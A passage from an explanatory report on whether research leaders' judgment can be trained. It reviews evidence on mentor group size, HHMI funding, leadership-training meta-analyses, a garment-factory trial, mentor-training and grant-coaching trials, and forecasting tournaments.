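Among all mentees, including those who left, those from small groups had higher average citations in all three fields. Small groups may therefore suit a field that loses most of its junior people to other careers. The choice is harder for a field whose main aim is to produce a few highly cited leaders, because in chemistry and physics, mentees from big groups were more likely to train very large numbers of people, even when those who left were counted.

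Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains much of the pattern. Mentees of more productive mentors were less likely to survive, perhaps because those mentors had less time for each student. In big groups, survivors had written more papers with their mentor during training than dropouts had, while in small groups there was little difference. But a busy PI could have given more attention to students who already looked promising. Randomly assigning meeting time within a large group would be a simple way to test whether attention itself improves survival.

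### Funding that tolerates failure

A scientist's environment still matters after training ends. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding established biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supports scientists for long periods, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and defined deliverables, and were unlikely to be renewed if the project failed.

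According to MIT News, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995, and followed them until 2006. The comparison group was NIH-funded scientists with similar early achievements. The researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike and compared how each scientist's output changed after the appointment. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of publications by 39 percent and the number of papers among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI investigators also moved into newer lines of research.

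HHMI chooses people it expects to excel, so some of these scientists may have been about to do better work anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso point out that HHMI investigators also had 35 percent more flops, papers with fewer citations than their own least successful earlier work, which should happen if they were taking more risks but not if they were merely on the rise. But the investigators also published 39 percent more papers overall, so about that many extra flops would be expected without any change in risk. The doubling of top papers is better evidence that something besides volume changed. HHMI appointments also bring money and prestige, and the study cannot fully separate their effects from those of tolerance for failure.

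The HHMI investigators received no training in choosing better problems. If the estimates are right, the same people chose differently because their funder would not punish them for a failed project. A scientist on short grants may know which question is most important and still work on a safer one. An organization that wants bolder research could change its own rules before it spends money on training or recruitment. Selectors who see a cautious publication record should also consider who funded the work.

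### Better judgment or better access

A good mentor can give a student judgment, a promising topic, expensive equipment, introductions and a reference letter from someone famous. All of these would raise citations and the chance of a professorship. An organization trying to train research leaders can provide many of the other advantages more directly, so it mainly wants the judgment.

Equipment is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least in mathematics, because the students Waldinger studied needed little of it. According to Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science database, his later work on German science found that losing scientists reduced a department's output more than the bombing of its buildings did.

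Inheriting a mentor's topic also seems to be a poor explanation for the success of the most successful students. Ma and colleagues found that protégés did best when they studied original topics and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. If sharing the mentor's topic were the main benefit, those who stayed closest should have done best. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, also link independence from the mentor with high impact. Brian Uzzi, one of Ma's coauthors, attributes their finding in Kellogg Insight to tacit knowledge that students learn from their mentors and apply to something new.

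Telling every student to abandon the mentor's topic would be a mistake. Students who choose their own topics may be more able or more confident, and those whose topics failed may have left research too early to appear in the data. The pivot penalty is another reason for caution, although a new graduate has less accumulated knowledge to lose than an established scientist. Advice to change topics is compatible with Xing's finding that survivors in big groups wrote more papers with their mentors, because a student can work closely with a mentor during training and choose a different topic afterward.

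Learning from more than one mentor may make independence easier. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, with both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. Postdoctoral mentors had more influence on later success than doctoral mentors, and researchers did better when they combined ideas from both. This fits the idea that a second mentor helps a student tell sound hunches from mere habits, but it could also mean that able people are better at combining ideas.

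Reputation and contacts are much harder to separate from judgment. NIH alumni later ran many of the leading American medical schools, so a young doctor who had trained at the NIH knew people who could hire him. The kind of work attendees did is the best evidence that they also learned something. Among those who went on publishing, 19.9 percent of attendees' papers were basic science, compared with 10.4 percent of nonattendees'. Attendees also did more research connecting laboratory findings with patient treatment, which was the NIH's specialty. Azoulay and colleagues argue that a prestigious name on a résumé would not produce such a lasting change in research style.

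Choosing a different kind of question for decades is at least partly a matter of research taste. But the men had also learned laboratory techniques, and someone who knows how to do molecular biology will naturally choose questions it can answer. The change in style is therefore better evidence that training shaped their choices than that it improved them.

Waldinger's data might allow a sharper test of whether professors' teaching or their contacts matter more. A student who finished at Göttingen in 1932 had completed his training under its professors, but a year later most of them could no longer help him find a job in Germany. A student who finished in 1926 had the same teaching and seven years of their support. If the two did equally well, after allowing for the general decline in German academic life, the teaching probably mattered more. If the 1932 graduate did no better than students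 who arrived after the dismissals, the contacts probably mattered more.

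## Trials and meta-analyses of workplace leadership training

A workplace leadership course gives managers little besides instruction, practice and feedback, so if they lead better afterward, the teaching is more likely to be the reason than it would be with a mentor. Researchers have evaluated hundreds of these courses, but most taught ordinary managers rather than scientists.

### Four ways to measure success

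Lacerenza and colleagues (2017), in *Leadership training design, delivery, and implementation*, pooled results from 335 samples of employees and sorted the outcomes into the four levels that the training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959. The last column of the table translates each effect size into a share of people, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Level | What researchers measure | Effect size (d) | Trained leaders above the average untrained leader |
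|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | What participants think of the course | 0.63 | 74% |
| Learning | Knowledge, skills and attitudes | 0.73 | 77% |
| Transfer | Behavior at work | 0.82 | 79% |
| Results | Benefits to the organization or the leader's staff | 0.72 | 76% |

These effects are large. With no effect, the last column would be 50 percent. An effect of 0.82 also means that a randomly chosen trained leader would behave better at work than a randomly chosen untrained one about 72 percent of the time.

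Courses had larger effects when the organizers first did a needs analysis to find out what participants lacked. Larger effects were also associated with feedback, several spaced sessions, training at the workplace, face-to-face teaching, and a combination of teaching methods, especially one that included practice. Feedback from many people may not be necessary. ScienceForWork's *A Quick-Start Guide to Leadership Training Done Right* notes that Lacerenza and colleagues found no significant difference between feedback from one source and combined feedback from supervisors, peers and subordinates.

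The evidence on training length is mixed. Fisher College of Business, drawing on the same meta-analysis, recommends more or longer sessions because longer total training time worked best. In *Leadership development*, Barends, Rousseau and colleagues (2023) reviewed 43 studies. They recommend at least three days of training, repeated periodically, but add that short courses with clear objectives may work as well as long, complex ones.

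The features on this list may not have caused the better results, even though feedback and practice are also central to Ericsson's deliberate practice. Lacerenza and colleagues compared different courses in different organizations, and a company that analyzes its managers' needs probably also hires better instructors. With 15 features tested against several outcomes, a few could also look important by chance.

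### Why the estimates differ

Earlier meta-analyses produced different figures, partly because they pooled different studies. The table draws on the comparison that Lacerenza and colleagues published with their results. It also uses summaries of the older work from Barends and colleagues and from *A meta-analytic review of leadership impact research* (Avolio, Reichard and colleagues, 2009).

| Meta-analysis | People | Studies | Designs | Finding |
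|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and Day (1986) | Managers | 70 | Only studies with a separate comparison group | Training was moderately effective |
| Collins and Holton (2004) | Managers | 83 | Each design analyzed separately | 0.96 to 1.37 for knowledge, about 0.39 for performance |
| Avolio and colleagues (2009) | Leaders in training experiments | 37 | Experiments, with or without random assignment | 0.60 across all outcomes |
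| Powell and Yalcin (2010) | Private-sector employees | 62 | Each design analyzed separately | Little improvement in training over the decades |
| Lacerenza and colleagues (2017) | Employees | 335 | All designs combined | 0.63 to 0.82 |

In Collins and Holton's analysis, the effect of training on knowledge was more than twice its effect on performance, so an average across outcomes depends heavily on how many studies tested knowledge at the end of the course.

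The type of organization may matter too. Avolio and colleagues pooled leadership experiments, many of which used actors or written scenarios instead of training, and found an effect of 0.34 in for-profit organizations and 0.74 in nonprofit ones. If training follows the same pattern, a meta-analysis limited to private companies, like Powell and Yalcin's, should give a lower average. However, more than half of the experiments Avolio and colleagues pooled took place in laboratories, and many of those probably count as nonprofit because a university ran them.

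Another difference is how researchers calculate d. Suppose a course raises scores by 5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, so that d is 0.5. A researcher who tested the same people before and after could instead divide by the standard deviation of their individual gains. If their two scores correlate at 0.8, that is:

10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 6.3

The same 5 points now give a d of 5 ÷ 6.3, or about 0.79. Lacerenza and colleagues used a method that puts both kinds of study on one scale. Burke and Day avoided the problem by leaving out before-and-after studies, but this excluded most of the research.

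Avolio and colleagues converted their average effect into an imaginary case in which half of all participants succeed, including 66 percent of the treated group and 34 percent of the comparison group. Nielsen (2021), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, mistakenly cites them for the claim that about 34 percent of leadership training programs fail to achieve their aims. Avolio and colleagues did not count failed programs, and their figures cover all leadership experiments, most of which involved no training.

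### How far to trust the averages

Many studies of leadership training have no comparison group. The list of studies published by Lacerenza and colleagues includes 182 samples from authors whose names begin with A to L, and 111 of these only compared leaders before and after a course. Leaders might score better the second time because they have seen the questionnaire before. Or their employer might have sent them on the course after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

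Surprisingly, the missing comparison groups do not seem to explain the high averages. Among the same samples, the median effect is 0.39 in the before-and-after studies and 0.60 in the 65 with a comparison group. These comparisons could still be unfair if leaders who volunteer for a course are keener to improve than those who don't.

Publication bias looks like a bigger problem. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish successful results. The median effect is 0.56 in the published samples from A to L and 0.29 in the unpublished ones. Some of that gap may be because unpublished reports, such as dissertations, evaluate weaker courses. Lacerenza and colleagues reduced the bias by including unpublished work, but they could not include evaluations that nobody wrote up.

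Some of the individual results are hard to believe. One study of nine people found an effect of 11.3 standard deviations, which for men's height would be a gain of about 80 centimeters. That study hardly moves the average, because the meta-analysis gives more weight to larger samples. Two large before-and-after studies are more worrying because they supply about four-fifths of the people in the A to L samples that measured organizational results. One found an effect of 1.34 in about 2,300 people, and the other found 0.35 in about 4,000. Weighted by size, they average 0.71, so the overall estimate of 0.72 for results may depend heavily on two studies that had no comparison group and found very different effects.

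Self-ratings are another weakness, as in the twin studies of leadership style. Nielsen found that leaders and their followers disagreed about which types of leader had improved most. But Barends and colleagues report broadly similar effects whether the ratings came from the leaders themselves, their superiors, their peers or their subordinates, so self-flattery is less likely to explain the whole effect. However, colleagues often know who attended the course and may expect a change.

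Short follow-up may be less of a problem for measuring everyday behavior. Barends and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of randomized studies in which trainees gradually forgot the facts they had learned, but their skills and leadership behavior held steady or improved. Choices of research problem may take years to show results, so the same follow-up could miss any effect of training on those choices.

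### A randomized trial in garment factories

Many of these problems disappear when researchers assign training by lottery and measure output instead of opinions. *On the Allocation and Impacts of Managerial Training* (Adhvaryu, Murathanoglu and Nyshadham, 2023) describes such a trial with 1,849 supervisors at Shahi Exports, a large Indian garment manufacturer. A lottery assigned 928 of them to 25 weekly one-hour sessions. The sessions used role-playing and case studies to teach communication, stress management, problem solving, planning and motivating workers.

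Trained supervisors did much better on tests of the material, while the comparison group did not improve significantly. This is weak evidence of better leadership, because some questions asked whether supervisors agreed with the course's message, such as whether managing change is a manager's responsibility. The efficiency of their sewing lines is much stronger evidence. The company already recorded this for each line, as the number of garments made as a percentage of the line's target. Efficiency averaged about 56 percent in the comparison group. During the program, lines where every supervisor had the training were 4.1 percentage points more efficient than lines with no trained supervisors. In the six months after the program, they were 3.3 points more efficient.

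The standard deviation of efficiency between lines was 9.3 points before the program, so the later gain corresponds to a d of about 0.35, roughly half of Lacerenza and colleagues' average for results. Careful measurement of output produced a smaller effect here, but one trial cannot show that the average is twice as high as it should be.

Adhvaryu and colleagues also asked the supervisors' managers to rank who would benefit most, then held the lottery separately within groups with high, moderate and low rankings. Six months after the program, productivity had barely risen on lines with highly recommended supervisors, but had risen 6.6 points on lines with less recommended ones.

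The managers seem to have known who needed help. They had separately rated each supervisor's management skill on a five-point scale, and each extra point reduced the gain after training by about 4.6 percentage points. Adhvaryu and colleagues used their data to estimate what would happen if the company trained half of its lines:

| How the company chooses whom to train | Estimated gain in efficiency |
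|---|---|
| Managers' recommendations | About 0 points |
| At random | 2.8 points |
| Lowest-rated management skill | 5.2 points |

Adhvaryu and colleagues think the managers were using the course to keep supervisors from leaving. A manager whose supervisor quits has to help find and train a replacement, and often does the supervisor's job in the meantime. Training made highly recommended supervisors 22 percent less likely to quit and those recommended less highly 3 percent less likely, though the trial was too small to establish that these effects differed. A PI who nominates students for a course might likewise choose the ones she most wants to keep in her group.

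Adhvaryu and colleagues did not publish an analysis plan in advance, which gave them more freedom to pick out striking results. But they ran a separate lottery within each level of recommendation, so they must have intended to compare those levels from the start.

These results, like those of the NIH program, are some evidence against the view that training works only on people with prior aptitude. In the factories, people who were already good at managing gained the least, and Barends and colleagues found similar diminishing returns in several other studies.

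This result may not apply directly to research, for two reasons. First, all the supervisors in the trial were already doing the job, so even the lowest rated had some aptitude for it. Second, a course in basic management teaches less to someone who has already mastered the basics, but nobody masters choosing research problems in the same way, so even a very good researcher might have plenty to learn.

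### Trials that separate kinds of training

The garment trial tested one program as a whole, but Uckat and Woodruff (2020), in *Learning what to look for*, describe a trial that could show which kind of training helps. They randomly divided candidates for supervisory jobs into three groups. The first immediately took a four-day course in soft skills (such as assertive communication) and a five-day course in technical skills (such as quality control). The second took the soft-skills course immediately and the technical course about six months later. The third waited six months for both. During those six months, comparing the first two groups shows what the technical course adds, and comparing the last two shows what the soft-skills course does on its own. A research organization could use the same design for courses on supervising students and designing experiments, and everyone would eventually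 get both.

Some researchers have compared training with selection. Adhvaryu, Nyshadham and Tamayo (2019), in *Managerial Quality and Productivity Dynamics*, combined two years of daily production data with surveys of line managers. Production lines did better under managers who paid close attention to their workers, acted without waiting for instructions, and believed they could influence events. In simulations, the company gained a lot both from screening job applicants with psychological tests and from training its existing managers, though these gains depend on the model's assumptions. J-PAL's *Soft Skills Training for Supervisors to Boost Productivity and Worker Satisfaction* describes a more direct test, a randomized trial of different combinations of screening and training with 1,200 supervisors in 53 Indian garment factories. Such a trial can show whether training adds anything once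 a company selects well, which is close to what a funder of research leaders needs to know.

### What this training shares with leading research

Most leadership courses cover the part of a PI's job that involves supervising people. QIC-WD's *Leadership Training*, a guide from an American center for improving the child welfare workforce, divides the content of such courses into managing oneself, dealing with others, leading, and business skills. According to Barends and colleagues, general management skills such as setting goals, appraising performance and managing time carry over best to the job, followed by interpersonal skills such as listening and mentoring. PIs need all of these skills, and many have never been trained in them. Courses for scientists can build on this evidence with some confidence.

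The two jobs also overlap somewhat in setting priorities. A sewing supervisor arranges workers and machines when a new order arrives and moves people when a bottleneck appears, much as a PI moves a postdoctoral researcher from one project to another. But the supervisor finds out within hours whether the change worked, since the factory records output hourly, while a PI may wait months.

In the trial, the marketing department assigned orders to factories, and each order went to the next free line, which worked on it until it was complete. The supervisors therefore never had to decide whether an order was worth doing or whether to abandon it halfway, as a PI must with a project.

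More senior managers make more choices of this kind, but the evidence on training them is weaker. Across all of Avolio and colleagues' leadership experiments, the effect was 0.69 for frontline leaders, 0.46 for middle managers and 0.51 for top managers. Barends and colleagues describe the financial return on leadership training as unclear, especially for higher-level managers.

None of these meta-analyses or trials reports a separate measure of the quality of strategic choices. Lacerenza and colleagues' categories cover knowledge, attitudes, skills, job performance, and outcomes for staff and organizations. Better strategy might eventually improve an organization's results, but so might better morale or lower staff turnover. Avolio and colleagues pooled only two studies that measured organizational performance, with 45 participants in total.

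## Laboratory-management and mentoring courses for new principal investigators

Courses designed for scientists mostly teach management, though they could also teach what general management courses leave out, such as how to choose a research question. Many PIs never take one of these courses.

### How many PIs receive training

Nature surveyed scientists in 2018 about how their laboratories were run. *Values-Based Leadership*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), reports that two-thirds of laboratory heads said they had received no training in managing people or running a laboratory within the past year. Monya Baker of Nature gave the same fraction in a 2018 interview with the radio station CAI, but mentioned no time limit. If the question covered only the past year, a laboratory head who took a course five years earlier would count as untrained, and the share who had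 never had any training would be lower than two-thirds.

*Strengthening the UK Higher Education Research Workforce* (2025) reports a newer and larger survey by Vitae, a British organization that supports researchers' careers. The survey drew 13,334 responses from staff and research students at 53 institutions. Thirty-nine percent had completed leadership training, and 46 percent wanted it. Among research-only staff, who include many postdoctoral researchers hoping to run a group, only 29 percent had completed it and 57 percent wanted it. Vitae doesn't give separate figures for PIs, so the survey can't show whether their training has improved since 2018.

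The wording of the question also affects how many researchers report having been trained. *Profiling leadership* describes a survey of a few dozen biologists, about 38 percent of whom had received some leadership training. But 31 of the group leaders, about 94 percent, had received no formal training to help them lead their research group. Someone can take a general leadership course without learning anything about running a laboratory.

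Young researchers neglect leadership partly because universities don't reward it. In *The need for sustainable leadership in academia*, Haage and colleagues point out that scientists are judged on papers and funding, so young researchers learn to write articles and grant applications instead. They also have little time for training. In Vitae's survey, 43 percent of respondents spent one to four days on professional development in the past year, and 24 percent spent less than a day. A four-day course would take up a full year's training time for most of them.

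A 2020 review for the ESRC, Britain's main funder of social science, found that research leaders in the social sciences generally learn by trial and error, and that luck and a supportive mentor tend to be the most common elements of a successful career. A new PI who takes no course may learn to run a meeting by trial and error within a few months, but she learns very slowly which problems are worth choosing.

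### What the courses teach

The best-known American course began in 2002, when HHMI and the Burroughs Wellcome Fund brought beginning investigators together for several days. They ran it again in 2005 and turned the material into a free guide to hiring, mentoring, managing time and projects, keeping records, winning grants and publishing. HHMI has since tried other formats. *Fostering Accountability* describes a pilot program on personal leadership skills for about 200 HHMI-funded researchers.

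In Europe, the life sciences organization EMBO offers three- or four-day laboratory leadership courses, with versions for group leaders and for postdoctoral researchers. They concentrate on communication, feedback, conflict and team building. Britain's national research funder offers holders of its Future Leaders Fellowships workshops, coaching and mentoring throughout their fellowship. Fellows can therefore try something in their own group and then discuss how it went, which is hard to do much of during a four-day course away from the laboratory.

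Courses that teach only mentoring are usually shorter. *Development and assessment of a Mentor Training Workshop Series and Certificate Program* (Cameron, Carnethon and colleagues, 2025) describes eight 90-minute workshops a year at Northwestern University, with a certificate for faculty who complete at least nine hours.

Some of the most useful course content may be mundane. *The lab management practices of "Research Exemplars" that foster research rigor*, an interview study of successful PIs, recommends giving new PIs templates for protocols, laboratory manuals and meeting agendas so that they don't each invent their own. It also recommends teaching them how a leader's behavior shapes a group's culture.

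In all of these courses, "leadership" mostly means leading people. *Evaluating and supporting leadership, management, and mentoring* (McIntosh and Antes, 2025) divides the job of heading a research team into three roles. A leader builds relationships in which people feel respected and supported, a manager oversees daily operations, and a mentor helps people develop their careers. Deciding which question the group should pursue doesn't clearly belong to any of the three. ESRC found that most leadership courses for social scientists are mainly about managerial leadership. Of the six parts of research leadership, these courses therefore cover supervision well, deal with winning resources and setting priorities to some extent, and barely address choosing problems.

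### What participants and their trainees report

An evaluation can measure whether participants liked a course, how they rate their own skills afterward, what their trainees notice, whether they win more grants, or whether their research takes a better direction. The amount of evidence decreases roughly in that order.

Participants usually like these courses. Baker said that laboratory heads who found their leadership training useful outnumbered the rest of those trained by five to one. *Mentoring New and Early-Stage Investigators and Underrepresented Minority Faculty for Research Success*, a review of research from 2010 to 2020, includes an evaluation of an Emory University program that had supported 46 junior researchers, 100 percent of whom reported being very satisfied. But the program also gave them funding and protected time for research, so they might have been just as satisfied without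 any instruction.

Managers' confidence isn't a good measure of their skill. In Vitae's survey, 93 percent of managers felt confident about supporting their staff's career aspirations, but only 45 percent of research-only staff thought the route to promotion was clear. Some of those managers were probably less helpful than they believed.

*Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars* (Pfund, House and colleagues, 2014) reports the best trial of mentor training, which measured both mentors' self-ratings and what their mentees noticed. The trial recruited 283 mentor-mentee pairs at 16 academic health centers and randomly assigned 144 mentors to eight hours of training, usually in four sessions, and 139 to a comparison group. The trained mentors discussed case studies on communicating, agreeing on expectations, checking a mentee's understanding, dealing with diversity, encouraging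 independence and supporting careers.

Mentors and mentees rated the mentor on 26 skills, on a scale from 1 to 7, before the training and three months after it. At the second interview, they also rated the mentor's starting level again.

| Outcome | Trained mentors | Comparison mentors | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's self-rating, change from before to after | +0.40 | +0.18 | under 0.001 |
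| Mentor's self-rating, change from the remembered starting level | +0.70 | +0.20 | under 0.001 |
| Mentee's rating, change from the remembered starting level | +0.35 | +0.16 | 0.003 |
| Mentor reported changing at least one behavior | 87% | 42% | under 0.001 |
| Mentee noticed at least one improvement | 68% | 57% | 0.053 |
| Mentee noticed two or more improvements | 44% | 24% | 0.002 |

Pfund and colleagues found that two-thirds of mentees whose mentors took the course saw their mentor improve, but more than half of those whose mentors had no training also saw an improvement. The course therefore accounts for only about 11 percentage points, a much smaller effect than it would have seemed to have without the comparison group.

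The table omits Pfund and colleagues' comparison of the ratings mentees gave before the training with those they gave afterward, which showed no significant difference between the two groups (P = 0.20). A difference appeared only when mentees gave both ratings after the training. For mentors, rating themselves in retrospect can be more accurate, because the course may have taught them that they had started out worse than they thought. Mentees took no course, so this can't explain their answers, but they may have found a small change easier to see when they gave both ratings in one sitting. They are unlikely to have favored the course, since 93 percent of them did not know which group their mentor was in. The training probably changed how mentors behaved, but only modestly.

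Of the skills on the list, encouraging independence matters most for research judgment, because mentees who choose their own projects get practice at choosing. It was also one of three skills on which trained mentors' before-and-after self-ratings did not improve significantly more than the comparison group's. Looking back, trained mentors' mentees reported slightly more improvement in their mentors' encouragement of independence than the comparison group's mentees did (+0.33 compared with +0.15).

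The trial is also less informative about new PIs than about established ones, because its mentors averaged 15 years of experience. New PIs might gain more because they have more to learn. The mentors were volunteers, fewer than a quarter of those Pfund and colleagues contacted. The researchers did not measure whether mentees went on to win grants, publish more or run their own groups.

Weber-Main, Shanedling and colleagues (2019), in *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence*, tested a 90-minute online module as part of a course that also met in person. They concluded that online teaching is useful on its own or combined with in-person teaching, which would make basic mentor training very cheap to provide. Johnson, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *A mentor training workshop focused on fostering diversity engenders lasting impact*, surveyed mentors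 who had attended two-day workshops as early as 2013. This follow-up was much longer than three months, but they surveyed only attendees, so they could not tell how much those mentors would have improved without the workshop.

### Coaching for grant applications

The NIH-funded National Research Mentoring Network has spent years coaching researchers to win grants, which are easier to count than good mentoring. Its coaches treat grant writing as a skill that people learn through repeated practice. In *Variations of a group coaching intervention to support early-career biomedical researchers*, Weber-Main, Engler and colleagues (2022) describe groups of four or five researchers who meet a coach every two weeks for five months. Members circulate drafts beforehand, and the coach and the other members criticize them in each two-hour session.

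Near the end, each group holds a mock review. An outside expert criticizes the proposal for 15 minutes while its author listens in silence, and then they discuss it for another 15. This is much closer to deliberate practice than a management course is, because everyone works on a real task, gets feedback quickly and tries again.

The network's earlier programs had encouraging results. Of 545 participants, nearly 60 percent submitted an application within 18 months, and 41 percent of those who submitted won funding. The funding rate ranged from 24 to 59 percent across programs, but the programs also admitted different kinds of people.

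Okuyemi, Weber-Main and colleagues (2026, *Grant writing coaching groups*) ran a trial with 367 faculty members and postdoctoral researchers in 76 groups to find out which features of coaching help. Everyone received five months of coaching. The researchers randomly chose which groups could also have up to ten hours of individual coaching over the next 18 months, and which would involve each participant's scientific mentor. Those mentors reviewed an early draft of the aims, attended a session, and met with the coach and participant to compare their advice. In the other groups, the mentor and coach had no contact.

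This table shows the share of the 271 faculty members in the trial who won at least one national grant within 30 months.

| | Five months of coaching | Five months plus optional individual coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor and coach work separately | 25% | 30% |
| Mentor takes part in the coaching | 34% | 52% |

Of the faculty whose mentor took part, 42 percent won a grant, compared with 28 percent of those whose mentor did not. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of winning were 1.87 times as high with a participating mentor, with a plausible range from 1.07 to 3.27. The extra individual coaching had no clear effect after the same adjustment. Neither mentor participation nor extra coaching changed how many people applied, and neither helped postdoctoral researchers, who may already have had enough contact with their mentors.

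The benefit of involving mentors should be interpreted cautiously. By chance, 69 percent of the people in the groups that involved mentors had applied for a training grant before, compared with 52 percent of the others. Okuyemi and colleagues adjusted for this, but the groups may have differed in other ways too. When they analyzed faculty and postdoctoral researchers together, the adjusted effect was no longer statistically significant. They also randomized whole groups but used an ordinary logistic regression, which makes the results look more certain than they are if some coaches are much better than others.

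The benefit was clearest for mentored career awards, where the odds of winning were 3.32 times as high. NIH reviewers judge the mentor as well as the applicant for these awards, so a mentor who takes part may strengthen the application even if the applicant's own abilities haven't improved.

Faculty from underrepresented ethnic groups seemed to gain more than others from having their mentor involved. Their odds of winning a major research grant were 4.3 times as high when their mentor took part, while other faculty showed no benefit. This was one of many subgroup comparisons and could easily be due to chance. But the difference would make sense if these researchers find it harder to find mentors, as earlier studies suggest. It would also be consistent with the NIH's wartime program, whose effect shrank as other good training became available.

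Every participant received some coaching, so all of these comparisons are between kinds of coaching. To estimate the effect of coaching itself, Okuyemi and colleagues compared their faculty with national figures. Among those who applied for a major NIH research grant, 43 percent won one, while the national success rate for first-time investigators was 17.6 percent.

Much of that gap may have nothing to do with coaching. The national figure is the share of applications that succeed, while Okuyemi and colleagues counted the share of people who won at least one grant, however often they applied. If each application has an independent 17.6 percent chance, someone who applies twice has a 32 percent chance of winning at least once, and someone who applies three times has a 44 percent chance. The trial also admitted only people with preliminary data, suitable resources and time to write, who would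 probably have done better than average without a coach.

Okuyemi and colleagues thought it would be unethical to leave anyone uncoached, given the earlier results. But they had to turn away 158 eligible applicants because the groups were full. Assigning the available places by lottery would have created an uncoached comparison group without reducing the number of people coached. They cite a second trial from the same network, on coaching researchers to build a network of supporters. Mubasher and colleagues' 2021 paper on that trial deals mainly with the difficulties of running it.

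Even a large effect on grants would be weak evidence of better research judgment, because a PI can also win a grant by describing the same mediocre project more clearly. Participants had already chosen a problem and collected preliminary data before the first session. The coaches didn't need expertise in the topic, and much of what they taught was what reviewers expect, such as avoiding jargon and arguing convincingly for the work's importance. Still, some of the criticism must have led people to change their questions, particularly when a scientific mentor read the aims.

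### Researchers sent for retraining

Most courses attract volunteers, but universities send researchers to the Professionalism and Integrity Program, which James DuBois and colleagues run at Washington University in St. Louis. These researchers have run into trouble, for example by breaking the rules on human subjects or failing to oversee their staff. They attend a three-day workshop and have coaching calls over the following months. They learn to ask for help, question their own assumptions and think through consequences, and they make a plan for managing their laboratory better.

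DuBois and colleagues evaluated the first few dozen participants and reported better scores on a test of professional decision-making, along with better management habits. They did not assign participants at random, and a researcher who has just been in trouble would probably be more careful for a while anyway. Participants also had an obvious reason to say their habits had improved.

Still, this is a rare attempt to train a kind of judgment in PIs who had shown they lacked it. The test used realistic problems from researchers' work, so the gains are some evidence that adults well into a scientific career can learn to make certain decisions better. However, those decisions have fairly clear wrong answers, and a PI can learn of a mistake much sooner than she can learn whether her next project is worth five years. For example, an ethics board can tell her within days that she needs a consent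 form.

### Whether better supervision leads to better research questions

People who favor these courses can argue that a badly run laboratory leaves its head no time to think. Suppose a PI spends ten hours a week on avoidable problems, such as settling quarrels, searching for missing data and explaining the same procedure to each new student. If a course halves that, she gains about 230 hours over a 46-week working year, which she could spend reading, talking to colleagues and reconsidering what her group should work on. (These figures are invented.)

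Better supervision could also give her better information. A student who trusts her may tell her in the first week that an experiment isn't working, rather than hide it for months out of fear. She can then stop a failing project much earlier and get more accurate feedback on the kinds of project she tends to choose. This seems a better argument than the one about time, because it explains how a course on managing people could improve a decision about research.

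The opposing argument is that when most PIs choose a problem, they need a good knowledge of the field and evidence about whether their past choices were good, more than they need time or harmony. A course on giving feedback to students provides neither that knowledge nor that evidence. A PI who saves five hours a week might use them to write another grant application. A well-managed group could also carry out a poor idea more efficiently and with higher morale, which might make its leader less likely to doubt the idea. Good mentoring also takes time, so the course may not save the PI any hours.

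These arguments are more compatible than they seem. Management training could plausibly help a PI decide when to stop a project, because that decision depends on what her staff tell her, but do little to help her choose the next one. The courses cost little, and a funder has a reasonable case for paying for them if it wants groups to waste less effort on failing projects, but a much weaker case if it wants new research agendas.

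Neither Pfund and colleagues nor Okuyemi and colleagues measured the quality of the research directions participants chose. Even basic facts about how PIs run their groups are scarce. *Management in Scientific Labs*, a World Management Survey project by economists who want to measure lab management practices, describes current knowledge as "largely limited to anecdotes".

A trial could measure the course's effect on research directions. Organizers would offer the course to new PIs by lottery, wait two or three years, and then ask outside experts to rate each PI's newest project without knowing who had taken the course. Experts disagree a lot about such ratings, so suppose two experts' ratings of the same project correlate at only 0.2. Averaging five ratings per project raises the reliability to 5 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 0.56. A true improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would then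 appear as 0.3 × √0.56, or about 0.22. A four-in-five chance of detecting it would require about 310 PIs in each group and more than 3,000 ratings. That is about 620 PIs in total, more than twice the 283 mentors whom Pfund and colleagues recruited from 16 institutions, so it would probably take a large national funder to run the trial.

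## Experiments that try to train judgment directly

A trial of research directions needs hundreds of PIs because experts hardly agree on which direction is better. Predictions about world events are much easier to judge, since a few months later the event either has or hasn't happened. Psychologists have therefore been able to test whether training improves forecasts by randomly assigning people to training and scoring their predictions exactly.

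### How a forecasting tournament scores judgment

In 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before the end of the year. The Good Judgment Project, the group with the best forecasts, randomly assigned its forecasters to different kinds of training and teamwork. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which included 199 questions.

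Forecasters tried to get the lowest possible Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the probability someone gave to each outcome and what happened, added over the two outcomes. An outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the other as 0. If someone says an event is 90 percent likely and it happens, the score is:

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 1.62. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.50 whether or not the event happens.

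The rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect an average score of 0.42 if she says so. If she says 90 percent to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.50, the same as if she had said 50 percent. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) calls a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper". Grant applications have no such rule, so a PI who exaggerates the chance that her project will work may benefit.

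### What 45 minutes of training achieved

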